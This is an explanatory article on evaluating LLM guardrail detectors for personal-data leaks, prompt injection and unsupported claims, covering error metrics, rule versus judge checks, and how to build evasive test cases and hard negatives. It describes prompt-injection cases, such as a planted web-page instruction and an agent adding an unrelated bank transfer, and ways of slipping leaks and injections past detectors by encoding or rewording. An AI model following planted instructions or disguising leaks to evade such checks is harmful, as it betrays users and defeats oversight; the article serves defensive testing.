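# Testing PII, prompt-injection and hallucination detectors on cases written to evade them

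## What the three detectors do and how their errors are counted

Companies that build applications on large language models often add smaller programs to inspect the text that enters and leaves the model. Developers call such a program a detector, a filter or a guardrail. It returns a verdict on each piece of text, and the application then blocks the text, masks part of it or only logs the event. The large AI platforms offer detectors for leaked personal data, instructions planted in material that the model reads, and claims that the model's sources do not support.

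If a customer asks an online shop's support bot when a parcel will arrive, and the reply includes another customer's phone number, a PII detector should flag that reply. PII stands for personally identifiable information, which Microsoft defines as anything that can identify a particular individual, such as a name, an address or a passport number. Some PII detectors judge a text as a whole, and others mark the exact characters that contain PII. Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI (2026) released for anyone to download, does the latter. It sorts every fragment of a text into one of eight categories of private data or into none, so a sentence giving a man's name, address and phone number comes out with a placeholder for each. Its phone category covers only numbers associated with a private person, so a shop's switchboard number would not count, although it looks the same.

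Now suppose the bot can search the web and retrieves a page about a kettle that contains an instruction for the model to send the customer to a different seller. This is prompt injection, which is text planted in material a model reads to make the model follow the planter's instructions. It can work because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved page all reach the model as text. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls prompt injection indirect when the attacker controls an outside resource, such as this page, and direct when the attacker types the text in as a user. A prompt-injection detector should flag this page and pass an ordinary page that only describes the kettle.

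The third detector, the hallucination check, compares an answer with its source. For example, the shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return goods, and the bot answers that customers have 30 days and that the shop pays the postage. The check should flag the claim about postage, since the policy does not mention it. The AWS documentation page *Create your guardrail* counts a response as ungrounded if it is factually inaccurate or adds information that is not in the source. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* covers claims that the reference documents contradict or do not support, and excludes opinions and questions. By either standard, the flag is correct even if the shop does pay the postage. Other hallucination checks test claims against facts in general, so a tester has to decide which standard applies before labelling anything.

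### Where each detector sits

Microsoft distinguishes four points at which an application can screen text. The first two are the user's input and the final answer. The other two are in agents, applications in which the model carries out a task by calling tools such as a web search, a calendar or a payment service. A detector can inspect the call before the tool runs, or the tool's response before the model reads it.

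Most injection detectors screen text on its way into the model, while PII and hallucination checks usually screen what comes out. In Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, for example, the injection shields apply to the prompt, and the PII and groundedness filters apply to the model's output. Microsoft scans both user input and tool responses for instructions planted in documents. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, reports that agents usually have a small classifier read every tool output before it enters the model's context. If the classifier flags the output, the application drops it or stops and asks a human.

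The division has exceptions. The check in OpenAI's *Contains PII* can mask personal data in a user's message before the model receives it, and can also block a reply that contains personal data. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* departs further from the division by checking what the model is about to do. For example, if a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the model requests both the weather service and a bank transfer, the detector compares both calls with the user's request and flags the transfer as unrelated. It runs again on whatever the tools return.

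A detector's test cases should resemble the text it receives at its position in the system. In one of Liu's examples, an agent changes a user's password and the tool returns a one-line confirmation. PIGuard, an injection detector from 2025, gave that line the maximum score of 1.00, though it contained no instruction. A deployment that drops flagged outputs would have failed the user's task. Tests using only emails and web pages would have missed this error, because those don't look like the terse records that tools return.

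### A labelled test case

To count errors, a tester needs cases whose right answer is already settled. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* uses a simple format for them, a file with one case per line and three fields in each. The `id` field names the case, `data` holds the text, and `expected_triggers` lists the detectors under test, with "true" for each one that ought to fire. Two PII cases in this format might read:

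```
{"id": "pii-001", "data": "You can reach Ms. Ortega at home on 555-0123.", "expected_triggers": {"Contains PII": true}}
{"id": "pii-002", "data": "Part no. 555-0123 is back in stock.", "expected_triggers": {"Contains PII": false}}
```

The second line is a hard negative, a harmless case that resembles a bad one and is included to test for false alarms. The tool runs the detectors over the file, compares their results with the labels and reports the error measures defined below.

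For an injection case, the `data` field can hold a whole conversation. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* gives the Tokyo example in full: the user's question, a call to the weather service, a call that wires 100,000 to an unknown recipient, the weather service's reply and the model's answer. The label is "true", although the record contains no planted text and the weather service returns only a place and a temperature. The transfer makes the case bad, whatever caused it. A detector like the one Liu tested, which looks for instructions in tool outputs, would have no instructions to find here. Recall on cases like this one and recall on poisoned web pages therefore measure different abilities, even when both are called prompt-injection detection.

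The format also applies one label to the whole text, so a reply that leaks two phone numbers counts as caught even if the detector flags only one. It has no field for the type of evasion or for the plain case a disguised one came from. A tester who wants results by type has to keep that information elsewhere or include it in the `id`.

### Counting the errors

Each case is either bad or harmless, and the detector either flags it or lets it through, which gives four outcomes. A true positive is a bad case that the detector flags, and a false negative is a bad case that it misses. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless case that it lets through.

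Most detectors give each case a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and flag the case when its score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen. Suppose a PII detector has scored 1,000 of the support bot's replies, and people have established that 100 of them leak personal data and 900 do not. The table below groups the replies by score, using invented figures. The last three columns give the results if the developer sets the threshold at the bottom of each row's score range.

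| Score | Bad replies | Harmless replies | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 36 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 12 | 135 | 92% | 20% | 34% |
| Below 0.5 | 8 | 720 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

With the threshold at 0.7, the detector flags the 80 bad replies and 45 harmless ones in the top two rows. That makes 80 true positives, 45 false positives, 20 false negatives and 855 true negatives.

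Recall, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate matters to a customer with a harmless reply, while precision matters to an employee who reviews the flagged replies. Precision also depends on how common bad cases are. On a test set that is half bad, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. In live traffic, where leaks may be far rarer than one in ten, its precision would be much lower than 64%.

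Reports may also give F1 and accuracy. F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.71 here. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. It is a poor guide when most cases are harmless, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on these replies.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 92% but quadruples the false alarms, from 45 to 180. Recall is therefore not very informative without the false-positive rate, because any detector reaches 100% recall by flagging everything. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is meant to summarise a detector without picking a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random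 harmless one. The table's 100 bad replies and 900 harmless ones make 90,000 pairs. Each pair earns one point if the bad reply scores higher and half a point if the two tie. If replies in the same row count as tied, the total is 83,295 points, an AUROC of about 0.93. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

A detector with an AUROC that high can still be useless. OpenAI ran its injection check with several models on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them bad. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, the AUROC was 0.943, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate was zero. Precision at 80% recall was 0.982, which implies false alarms on about 1.5% of the harmless conversations. The model probably gave the same top score to most of the bad conversations and to slightly more than 1% of the harmless ones, so no threshold could separate them. The detector would have worked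 for a developer who could accept a 1.5% false-positive rate, but not for one who needed 1%. For this reason, many studies report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Liu uses 1% because a detector in an agent screens far more harmless outputs than injected ones.

Some errors in such a count come from failed runs or settings rather than from wrong classifications. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a detector fails to run, the application by default continues and records that the detector did not trigger. OpenAI's hallucination check does the same when the model behind it returns a garbled reply. These failures look like misses on bad cases and correct passes on harmless ones, which lowers the measured false-positive rate. A tester can switch on the strict mode, which raises an error instead, and count the failures separately. In masking mode, according to OpenAI, the PII check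 removes personal data without triggering, so a tester who counts triggers has to run it in blocking mode.

### Ordinary cases, accidental noise and evasion

Recall is an average over the bad cases the tester happened to include. Suppose that 80 of the 100 leaks in the table were plain, with the phone number written in the usual way, and 20 were disguised. If the detector caught 76 of the plain leaks and 4 of the disguised ones, its recall would still be 80%, but it would be 95% on the plain leaks and 20% on the disguised ones. Someone trying to get data out would use only disguised leaks, so the detector would catch about 20% of their attempts rather than 80%. A confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it estimates how much the figure might vary across samples with a similar mix of cases, and that person's attempts would all be disguised.

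Published scores on ordinary cases can be very high. With GPT-5, OpenAI's injection check caught 99.8% of the bad conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. But the documentation's example is an obvious mismatch, in which the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also looks up bank accounts. The check is designed to pass actions that help with the user's request, so its hard cases are harmful actions that resemble a step towards that request. A score on obvious mismatches doesn't measure how well it catches those. Recall can also drop sharply when nobody is targeting the detector. Liu found that PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one public benchmark and 2.1% in another, both at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu regards even these figures as upper bounds, since an attacker who targeted a particular detector would push them lower.

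An evasive case is a bad case written or altered so that a detector is likely to miss it. NIST describes evasion attacks as changes to an input that keep it similar to the original but alter the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Accidental noise can look similar, as when a customer mistypes an email address or a scanned form breaks a phone number across two lines. OpenAI's list of Privacy Filter's known weaknesses includes uncommon names, heavy punctuation and layout artefacts, all of which can occur without an adversary. The model card reports adversarial tests under a separate heading. OpenAI's older PII check has features meant to counter deliberate bypasses. It converts look-alike characters to their normal forms, strips invisible ones, and can search for personal data in encoded strings if the developer turns that option on.

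A test on misspelled text, however large, cannot replace a test on evasive text, because an evader keeps the changes that work and discards the rest. Typing errors are not selected this way, and most of them leave the detector's verdict unchanged. If a random alteration gets a leaked phone number past the detector one time in twenty, the detector has a recall of 95% on a test set of accidental errors. But someone who can try twenty different alterations, and can tell which ones succeed, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that does, if the attempts are independent.

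The three detectors differ in who, if anyone, is trying to evade them. A prompt injection always has a person behind it who wants it to work. A model may leak PII by accident or because a user asked for the data in a disguised form. Unsupported claims usually arise without anyone intending them, and some happen to resemble the source's wording. To test a hallucination detector, the tester therefore usually has to write false claims that look supported. Low recall on those claims reveals a weakness but doesn't show how often it will affect real answers.

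## Deciding what a rule can check and what needs judgement

Detectors use two kinds of check. A rule-based check follows a fixed procedure, such as matching a pattern, verifying a checksum or making an exact comparison. For example, a short program can catch an invented page reference by looking the page up. A judgement-based check interprets meaning, which is necessary to see that a plausible claim goes beyond its source. The interpreter may be a trained classifier, a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether a text is bad. An evader gets past the two kinds of check in different ways, so a tester has to know which kind each part of a task calls for.

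### Splitting one answer into parts

Suppose section 4 of the shop's returns policy reads "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days of delivery." A customer asks about a kettle, and the support bot answers:

> Your refund will go to card 4111 1111 1111 1111. Our policy says that "customers may return unused goods within 30 days of delivery" (Returns Policy, section 4), so you can send the kettle back any time this month.

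| Part of the answer | What a rule can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Card number | Whether the digits pass a checksum and match a card in the shop's records | Whether this reader should see it |
| Quotation | Whether the words occur in the policy | Whether the bot left out words that change the meaning |
| Citation | Whether section 4 exists and contains the quotation | Whether section 4 supports the conclusion |
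| Paraphrase | Whether the dates fit, if the delivery date is known | Whether the advice overstates the policy |

The checksum for payment cards is the Luhn test. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The number above is a dummy that developers use to test payment systems, and its total is 30. One in ten random strings of digits also passes, so the test can't show that anybody holds the card, though a comparison with the shop's records can.

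A program can check the quotation by looking for an exact match, ignoring differences such as the bot's lowercase "c" where the policy has a capital. But if the bot had quoted only "within 30 days of delivery", the match would have succeeded and the customer would not have learned that the goods must be unused. The paraphrase leaves out this condition. Whether it overstates the policy depends on what the customer has said about the kettle, and two careful people might label it differently. The same difficulty arises in testing hallucination checks.

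Splitting the answer saves labelling work because a program can label the parts that a rule can check. It also lets the tester report recall separately for invented section numbers and overstated paraphrases.

PII also includes some types that a rule can check and others that need judgement. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) notes that card numbers, social security numbers and personal email addresses have fairly precise definitions, while job titles, city names and biographical details are often sensitive only in combination or in a particular context. A pattern can match a phone number's format, but it can't determine whose number it is, or whether a name belongs to a customer or to the author of a cookbook on sale.

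A rule can detect leaks more easily if the tester knows the protected data in advance. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) describes such a test formally. A fixed decoder *R* converts the output *y* into a standard form, and the output counts as a leak if *R(y)* belongs to the set *K* of protected strings. The test can catch translated or encoded strings only if *R* can undo the translation or encoding. It also ignores where the text came from, so it would flag a bot that repeated a customer's own phone number to them.

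For prompt injection, a rule can search a web page for strings from known attacks or check whether a payment goes to an approved account. It is harder for a rule to determine whether an instruction is meant for the model. A kettle's manual, for example, contains many instructions, all meant for the kettle's owner. An article about prompt injection may quote a known attack in full without being intended to make a model obey it, and a string search would flag the article.

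### What each kind of check catches

How many leaks a rule misses depends on their form. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave agents built on five models from 2024 office tasks such as booking a patient's appointment. They looked for private details that the agents had passed on unnecessarily, and compared several detectors on 1,000 labelled text segments.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
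|---|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Markers, patterns and name recognition | 18.0% | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| LLM judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% | 94.1% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% | 95.2% |

We can learn little about ordinary PII patterns from the top row, because that search looked only for unique strings the researchers had planted in the data. Its precision was therefore perfect by design. The next row adds patterns for social security numbers, card numbers that pass the Luhn test and medical diagnosis codes, and software that recognises names. Its recall was still low because most of the leaks had no fixed format. Of the leaks the full system found in the benchmark, 82% were reworded facts, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnosis code. The patterns would have done far better on a test set of card numbers.

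The judge in this comparison was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Its misses included medical facts paraphrased without a diagnosis code. Formatted strings still caused false alarms, and El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of an internal ticket number formatted like a social security number.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) scored models' responses with both an exact-string rule and an LLM judge, and for most models the two scores were within a few percentage points. But the rule cleared 54% of Claude 4.5's responses and the judge only 44%, because the model had reprinted private data in a different format. For several Qwen 3.5 models, the rule was stricter by 4 to 7 points. It flagged private data in the model's visible reasoning, while the judge passed the response because the final answer was a refusal. The rule was arguably right on those responses, since anyone who can read the reasoning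 has the data.

*Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of information passed between agents, reports scores from both a phrase matcher and a judge, and treats neither as the truth. The matcher used a list of forbidden phrases and their aliases. The researchers compiled this list by labelling all 144 outputs that GPT-5-mini produced in one experiment, so it was complete for those outputs by construction. They added the judge to catch paraphrases. In a later experiment, its recall was 97.8% on GPT-5-mini's outputs and 94.9% on DeepSeek-R1-32B's, with precision above 97%.

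A word list that covers every case its writers have read may still catch nothing new. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that turns the findings of simulated attacks into search rules for security logs. As a basic check, Maiorano ran seven keyword rules for attacks on language models against log lines made from their own keywords, and all seven fired. None fired on 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The keywords were phrases typical of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, but the AdvBench prompts ask for harmful help in plain prose. Maiorano writes that the rules caught "attack syntax but not attack intent". The AdvBench prompts are not injections, so this result doesn't estimate the rules' recall on injections. But a keyword rule for injections would also miss an attack worded to avoid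 its keywords.

Maiorano then added terms for kinds of harm, and patterns that pair a verb such as "create" with a harmful object. The new rules fired on 31 of the 50 prompts in a prototype and on 30 in the finished software. The prototype also flagged 4 of 26 harmless look-alikes, including a question about the history of computer viruses. When Maiorano ran the finished rules in a live log-search system, they fired on only 15 of the 50, because that system handled word boundaries and capital letters differently. A tester therefore needs to run a rule in the software that will use it. The 50 prompts were also no longer a clean test, because Maiorano had revised the rules after they failed on those prompts. The live system caught 7 of 50 prompts from a second collection, HarmBench.

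The best check can also depend on which model wrote the text. Ahrend and colleagues put eleven types of invented PII into prompts for six models from 2024 and 2025, then asked the models to reason step by step and give the data back. They tested five detectors ("gatekeepers") on the models' reasoning and answers.

| Gatekeeper | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 41.4% | 0.632 |
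| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32.1% | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and other entities | 56.0% | 0.841 |
| LLM judge, o4-mini | 49.2% | 0.682 |
| LLM judge, Claude Opus | 84.8% | 0.741 |

The risk-weighted score is a weighted average of F1 across the types of PII. Card and social security numbers have a weight of 9, types such as phone numbers and dates of birth have 3, and types such as names and job titles have 1. The rules had patterns for seven of the eleven types but none for names, sex, job titles or companies, which partly explains their low recall. The weighting favours the types they covered, and they come much closer to the Opus judge on this score.

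The averages hide large differences between models. On text from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, the Opus judge had a risk-weighted F1 above 0.99. On text from DeepSeek-R1 it fell to 0.256, and the rules scored highest, at 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that R1's long reasoning transforms the data in ways that escape detection, but this is doubtful because they counted only PII that reappeared verbatim after simple normalisation. They did not try to evade the gatekeepers, so these figures are all for ordinary leaks.

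### Whether rules are harder to fool

In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) found that rules in a related field were easy to fool, despite their reputation for being hard to fool. They studied tools that attack a computer system as a test and then decide from its response whether the attack worked. These tools are not output detectors, and the attacker wanted them to confirm a weakness that did not exist, whereas someone evading a detector wants it to miss something bad.

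The rule Fujiyama and Shamim tested failed once the attacker controlled 2% of the response. Five of the eight LLM judges failed at a median share of 50%, and the other three hardly failed at any share. All eight were open-weight models with between 6.7 and 16 billion parameters, and Fujiyama and Shamim make no claim about frontier models.

The researchers could forge a confirmation from nine of the tool's 15 rule-based checks. All nine based their decision on data that the attacker could write. The other six relied on something out of the attacker's reach, such as a secret value that the tester had generated for that run, so being rule-based did not in itself make a check weak. The researchers then read the source code of 16 more checks and predicted which ones they could forge. All 16 predictions were right, or 13 under the narrower definition of the attacker they had started with.

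In studies of mathematics, rules tend to do better than LLM judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that grade a model's answers during training. These studies treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their error rates need converting before they can be compared with a detector's. On one set of problems, a rule that compared final answers with a reference accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. If a wrong answer is the positive case, that is a recall of 100% at a false-positive rate of 10.4%. An LLM judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, a recall of 66.4% at a false-positive rate of 16.2%.

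Most of the rules' false alarms come from formatting. A program that compares strings will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers unless it is set to treat them as equal. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. A report on a rule-based check should therefore state how the check was configured.

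The judges in these studies were also easy to trick. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that every judge that generates a written verdict was highly vulnerable to simple patterns such as meaningless text, and larger models were also vulnerable. In another study in the review, Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, approved answers with no content 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time.

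These results fit together if we consider where each rule gets its evidence. The mathematics rule compares an answer with a reference that the model under test cannot change, while the security rule searched a response that the attacker had partly written. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. They also describe a rule that failed in logic, a field close to mathematics. The rule checked only the labels that a model predicted in a puzzle, and one model satisfied it on up to 74% of the hard puzzles by listing labels without finding the principle behind them.

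Some output detector rules are much easier to evade than others. PII patterns and injection keywords search text that an evader can easily reword or reformat. The check on the bot's quotation is harder to evade because the shop wrote the policy that the quotation is checked against. If the bot had quoted a web page instead, the page's author could have made any false statement pass by publishing it. A comparison with stored customer numbers falls in between, because the evader cannot alter the records but can change how a number appears in the output.

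### Combining a rule and a judge

Developers often run two detectors and flag a text if either one does. Suppose the first has a recall of 0.7, the second 0.8, and the test has 100 bad cases. If their misses are independent, the second detector catches 80% of the 30 cases the first one misses, which is 24. Six cases get through, and the combined recall is 0.94. If the second detector catches everything the first does, the first adds nothing and the combined recall is 0.8.

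In general, the combined recall is the sum of the two recalls minus the share of cases that both catch:

0.7 + 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.94 if the misses are independent

0.7 + 0.8 − 0.70 = 0.80 if the second catches everything the first does

Two detectors used together could reach a recall of 1.0 if they never missed the same case. Their separate recall figures don't show how much their misses overlap, so the tester has to run both on the same cases and count the ones that both miss.

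Evidence from groups of LLM judges is against assuming independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges label the same items and found a mean correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the mean correlation:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

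All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) calculates how correlated errors affect a series of tests that a model must pass before release, when each test misses a flaw 30% of the time. With independent tests, requiring the model to pass 15 of 20 was enough to meet a 99% target. At a correlation of 0.3, no series of up to 40 tests could meet it, even if the model had to pass every one, because a flaw that evades several tests tends to evade the rest.

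A rule and a judge work differently, so their misses may overlap less than those of two judges. In the AgentLeak comparison, the markers, patterns and name recognition had a recall of 18.0% and the judge had 92.6%. If their misses were independent, their combined recall would be 93.9%, and the full system reached 93.4%. That last figure needs some caution because the full system also had a lower false-positive rate than the judge alone, which is impossible on the same cases if it flagged whatever any part flagged. Either it combined the verdicts in some other way or the figures come from different runs.

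Even if the two detectors' misses are nearly independent on ordinary cases, they may not be on evasive ones. For example, a phone number in an encoding that neither detector can decode gets past both. The count of shared misses therefore has to come from the evasive cases.

The way a system combines a rule and a judge can make it easier to fool than either one alone. Fujiyama and Shamim tested a system that confirmed a weakness if either the rule or a panel of judges did. Attackers could forge a confirmation from the rule alone 97% of the time and from the panel alone 6% of the time. They could forge one from the combined system 99% of the time, because they only had to fool one part.

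Someone trying to evade an output detector wants the verdict "harmless", so neither the rule nor the judge should be able to clear a text alone. The rule can do so when it screens everything and sends only suspicious texts to the judge. If the rule has a recall of 0.7 and the judge 0.8, this system catches 56% of bad cases when their misses are independent, and never more than 70%, although the judge alone would catch 80%. It is safer to flag whatever the rule catches and send everything else to the judge. This catches at least 80%, but the developer has to pay for many more calls to the judge and accept the rule's false alarms.

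Cases with incomplete evidence can also go to a person. Fujiyama and Shamim tried a policy that confirmed a weakness only if at least one unforgeable check or two forgeable checks fired. If only one forgeable check fired, the case went to an analyst. No forgery succeeded, and the policy missed none of the findings the original rules confirmed. It sent the analyst none of the untampered negative cases but 97% of the attacked ones, so anyone who could launch many attacks could still fill the analyst's queue.

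## Writing and labelling the evasive cases

To build a test set of evasive cases, the tester first describes what the attacker wants, what they know about the detector and how many attempts they have. Someone who wants another customer's phone number from a shop's support bot can use any reply that lets them recover it, so a reply that spells the number out in words counts as a leak. If they know that the shop relies on a pattern rule, they will ask for formats that the pattern doesn't cover. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) tests a defence that assesses the intent of a prompt and the harm in the response separately. The attacker in that test knows about the separation and words harmful requests to sound educational or defensive. A hallucination check usually has no attacker, so the tester instead lists the errors that matter, such as a wrong date or a missing condition.

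### From seeds to versions

The tester next collects seed cases, which are undisguised examples of what the detector should catch, to turn into evasive versions. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends writing dozens of examples per category by hand, as close as possible to what the system would meet in production, and then expanding the set with software. It also recommends checking for duplicates and for variety in length, vocabulary and topic. Google wrote this advice for tests of generative models, but it suits detectors too. The tester should also run the detector on the seeds, because if it misses the plain version of a leak, a miss on the disguised version is no evidence that the disguise worked.

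The tester then chooses the types of alteration. For PII, the tester might use unusual formats, digits written as words, encodings, and numbers split between two parts of a reply. For injections, the tester might use encodings, other languages, instructions split into pieces, and wording that avoids the vocabulary of known attacks. For unsupported claims, the tester might change numbers, drop conditions, and add causes that the source doesn't give. The table shows one PII seed at each step.

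| Case | Alteration | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | None | The last customer's home number is 555-0123. | Bad |
| Evasive version | Digits as words | The last customer's home number is five five five, oh one two three. | Bad |
| Failed version | Digits as words, two lost | The last customer's home number is five five five, oh one. | Discard |
| Hard negative | None | The spare part's number is 555-0123. | Harmless |
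| Matched hard negative | Digits as words | The spare part's number is five five five, oh one two three. | Harmless |

Each case needs a record of its seed and its type of alteration. The tester uses these records to report recall by type and to keep related cases together when dividing the set.

Templates can produce many versions of a case. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) combined 12 templates for office tasks, such as summarising or translating, with 48 short documents. A program then inserted an instruction within or after the document. Some instructions were attacks, and others were harmless requests, such as correcting a due date. This produced 3,433 of the dataset's 5,441 prompts. The rest were mostly attacks and questions with no document around them.

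Somebody then has to confirm that each rewritten version still contains what the detector should catch. In *Verifying Intent and Harm*, a rewritten prompt passes a separate check only if it keeps the original harmful aim, stays in the same threat category and adds no operational detail. The researchers regenerate a failed prompt once and drop it if it fails again. For PII, the equivalent check is whether a reader can still recover the number.

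A detector looks worse than it is if the tester keeps cases that the alteration made unreadable. Suppose a tester alters 200 leaks and makes 30 of them unreadable. If the detector catches 136 of the other 170 and none of the unreadable ones, its recall is 80%, but a tester who counts all 200 will report 68%. The tester should also publish the number of discarded cases for each type, because heavy alterations make leaks unreadable more often and the remaining cases may be mostly mild ones.

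### Matched hard negatives

A test also needs harmless cases altered in the same ways as the bad ones. Otherwise, a detector can score well by flagging every text that looks altered. Akhi demonstrated this with a classifier built on DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that also underlies public injection detectors from the companies ProtectAI and deepset. The first version, trained without encoded or split-up attacks, caught 23.3% of a set of encoded attacks. After Akhi added 24 examples of such attacks to the training data, the classifier caught 96.0%.

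But the added examples had also taught the classifier to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack. Its accuracy on harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%, which means it wrongly flagged about 91% of them. ProtectAI's second detector had the same fault, catching 98% of the encoded attacks but also flagging 88% of the harmless encoded prompts. Without the harmless prompts, both detectors would have looked excellent. These sets had only 50 prompts each, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

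Bad and harmless cases can differ in other ways that the tester didn't intend, such as length or the position of an instruction. Scoring a trivial rule on the set can reveal these differences. Akhi tested the rule that every instruction inside the document is an attack and every instruction after it is harmless. The rule was right on 54.4% of the prompts built from templates, barely better than guessing, so a detector could gain little from position alone.

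### Labels by construction and labels by review

When a program inserts a known attack into a harmless document, the tester knows the label without asking anyone to annotate it. These labels take little effort to produce, and they can mark exactly which words belong to the attack. A tester can label an agent's tool outputs by differential replay, which compares runs of the same task with and without the injection.

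Labels assigned by construction are wrong when the alteration doesn't have the intended effect. If a program changes "within 30 days" to "within a month" in the bot's answer, it will record a planted error, though many readers would accept the new claim as supported. Planted cases may also differ from the ones that occur in practice.

Real output comes unlabelled, so reviewers have to decide what is wrong with it. They need a written standard and should label cases independently, without seeing the detector's result. Google recommends human review wherever an automatic classifier is uncertain, and warns that raters may label the same content differently because of their backgrounds or beliefs. The tester can report how often reviewers agreed and give results for disputed cases separately. The detector under test must not supply the labels, since its recall would then be 100% by definition.

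### Holding back whole types

Developers use some of the finished cases to improve the detector or set its threshold, and the tester holds back the rest for the final test. Choosing the held-back cases at random isn't enough. Suppose 40 seeds have 15 versions each, and the tester holds back 60 of the 600 cases at random. For almost every held-back case, the developers will have seen other versions of the same seed among the remaining 540. The final test will then measure how well the detector recognises new versions of familiar cases.

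When Akhi split the prompts at random, the classifier was right on 100% of the held-back prompts, 70.1% of which began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi instead held back all encoded, split-up and foreign-language attacks, accuracy fell to 75.5%, with 65.7% recall and a false-positive rate of about 6%.

The second split also used new documents and new attack wording, so the missing types may not explain the whole drop, though they do seem to explain the missed attacks. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of the familiar types, even in new documents, but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks.

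Holding back templates within a type would not have revealed this weakness. The classifier still caught every test attack when the 24 added examples shared no introductory phrases or encodings with the test cases. A few examples of a type were enough for it to recognise new templates of that type, though adding them also caused the false alarms described above. Testers can find out how a detector handles an unfamiliar type only if its developers have seen no examples of that type.

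It helps to test new seeds and new types separately, since each can cause its own problems. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that make a model reveal its hidden instructions or retrieved documents, uses three held-back sets for the documents. One has new content in familiar attack templates, one has familiar content in new templates, and one has new content in new templates. A PII tester could do the same with seeds and alterations. If recall falls only when the alterations are new, the detector has trouble with new alterations rather than new seeds.

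Cases from public collections rarely come with a record of their seeds, so the tester has to search for near copies. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) counts the held-back prompts that share any run of 13 words with the training data, and also measures how similar each held-back prompt is to its nearest neighbour there. A word search will miss an encoded copy of a familiar case, because the two have no words in common. The tester also has to keep the held-back cases out of smaller decisions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) did not use them to design the detector's features, choose the model or set the threshold.

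A tester can also hold out a whole source from training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text, using the internal activations of four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. One model's AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

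Part of the problem may be that many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

Testers often don't know which types an outside supplier's detector was trained on. Encoding was a new type for Akhi's classifier. ProtectAI's second detector caught all 300 encoded attacks in Akhi's main test, probably because its developers had trained it on similar ones. A tester in this position can report that they didn't use the type in their own tuning, but not that it was new to the detector.

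### Who should write the cases

The detector's builders know its weak points and can write cases that target them. But they tend to test attacks they have already thought of, and they may reuse training material without noticing. Liu compared one released detector's published training data with the benchmark used to promote it and found that the two overlapped.

Outsiders who have not seen the detector are less likely to repeat its builders' assumptions, but they bring assumptions of their own. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that some harms may go unexamined if a set of test prompts leaves out the concerns of groups such as migrants or young people. In a PII test, for example, writers who use only names familiar to them won't find out if the detector misses other names.

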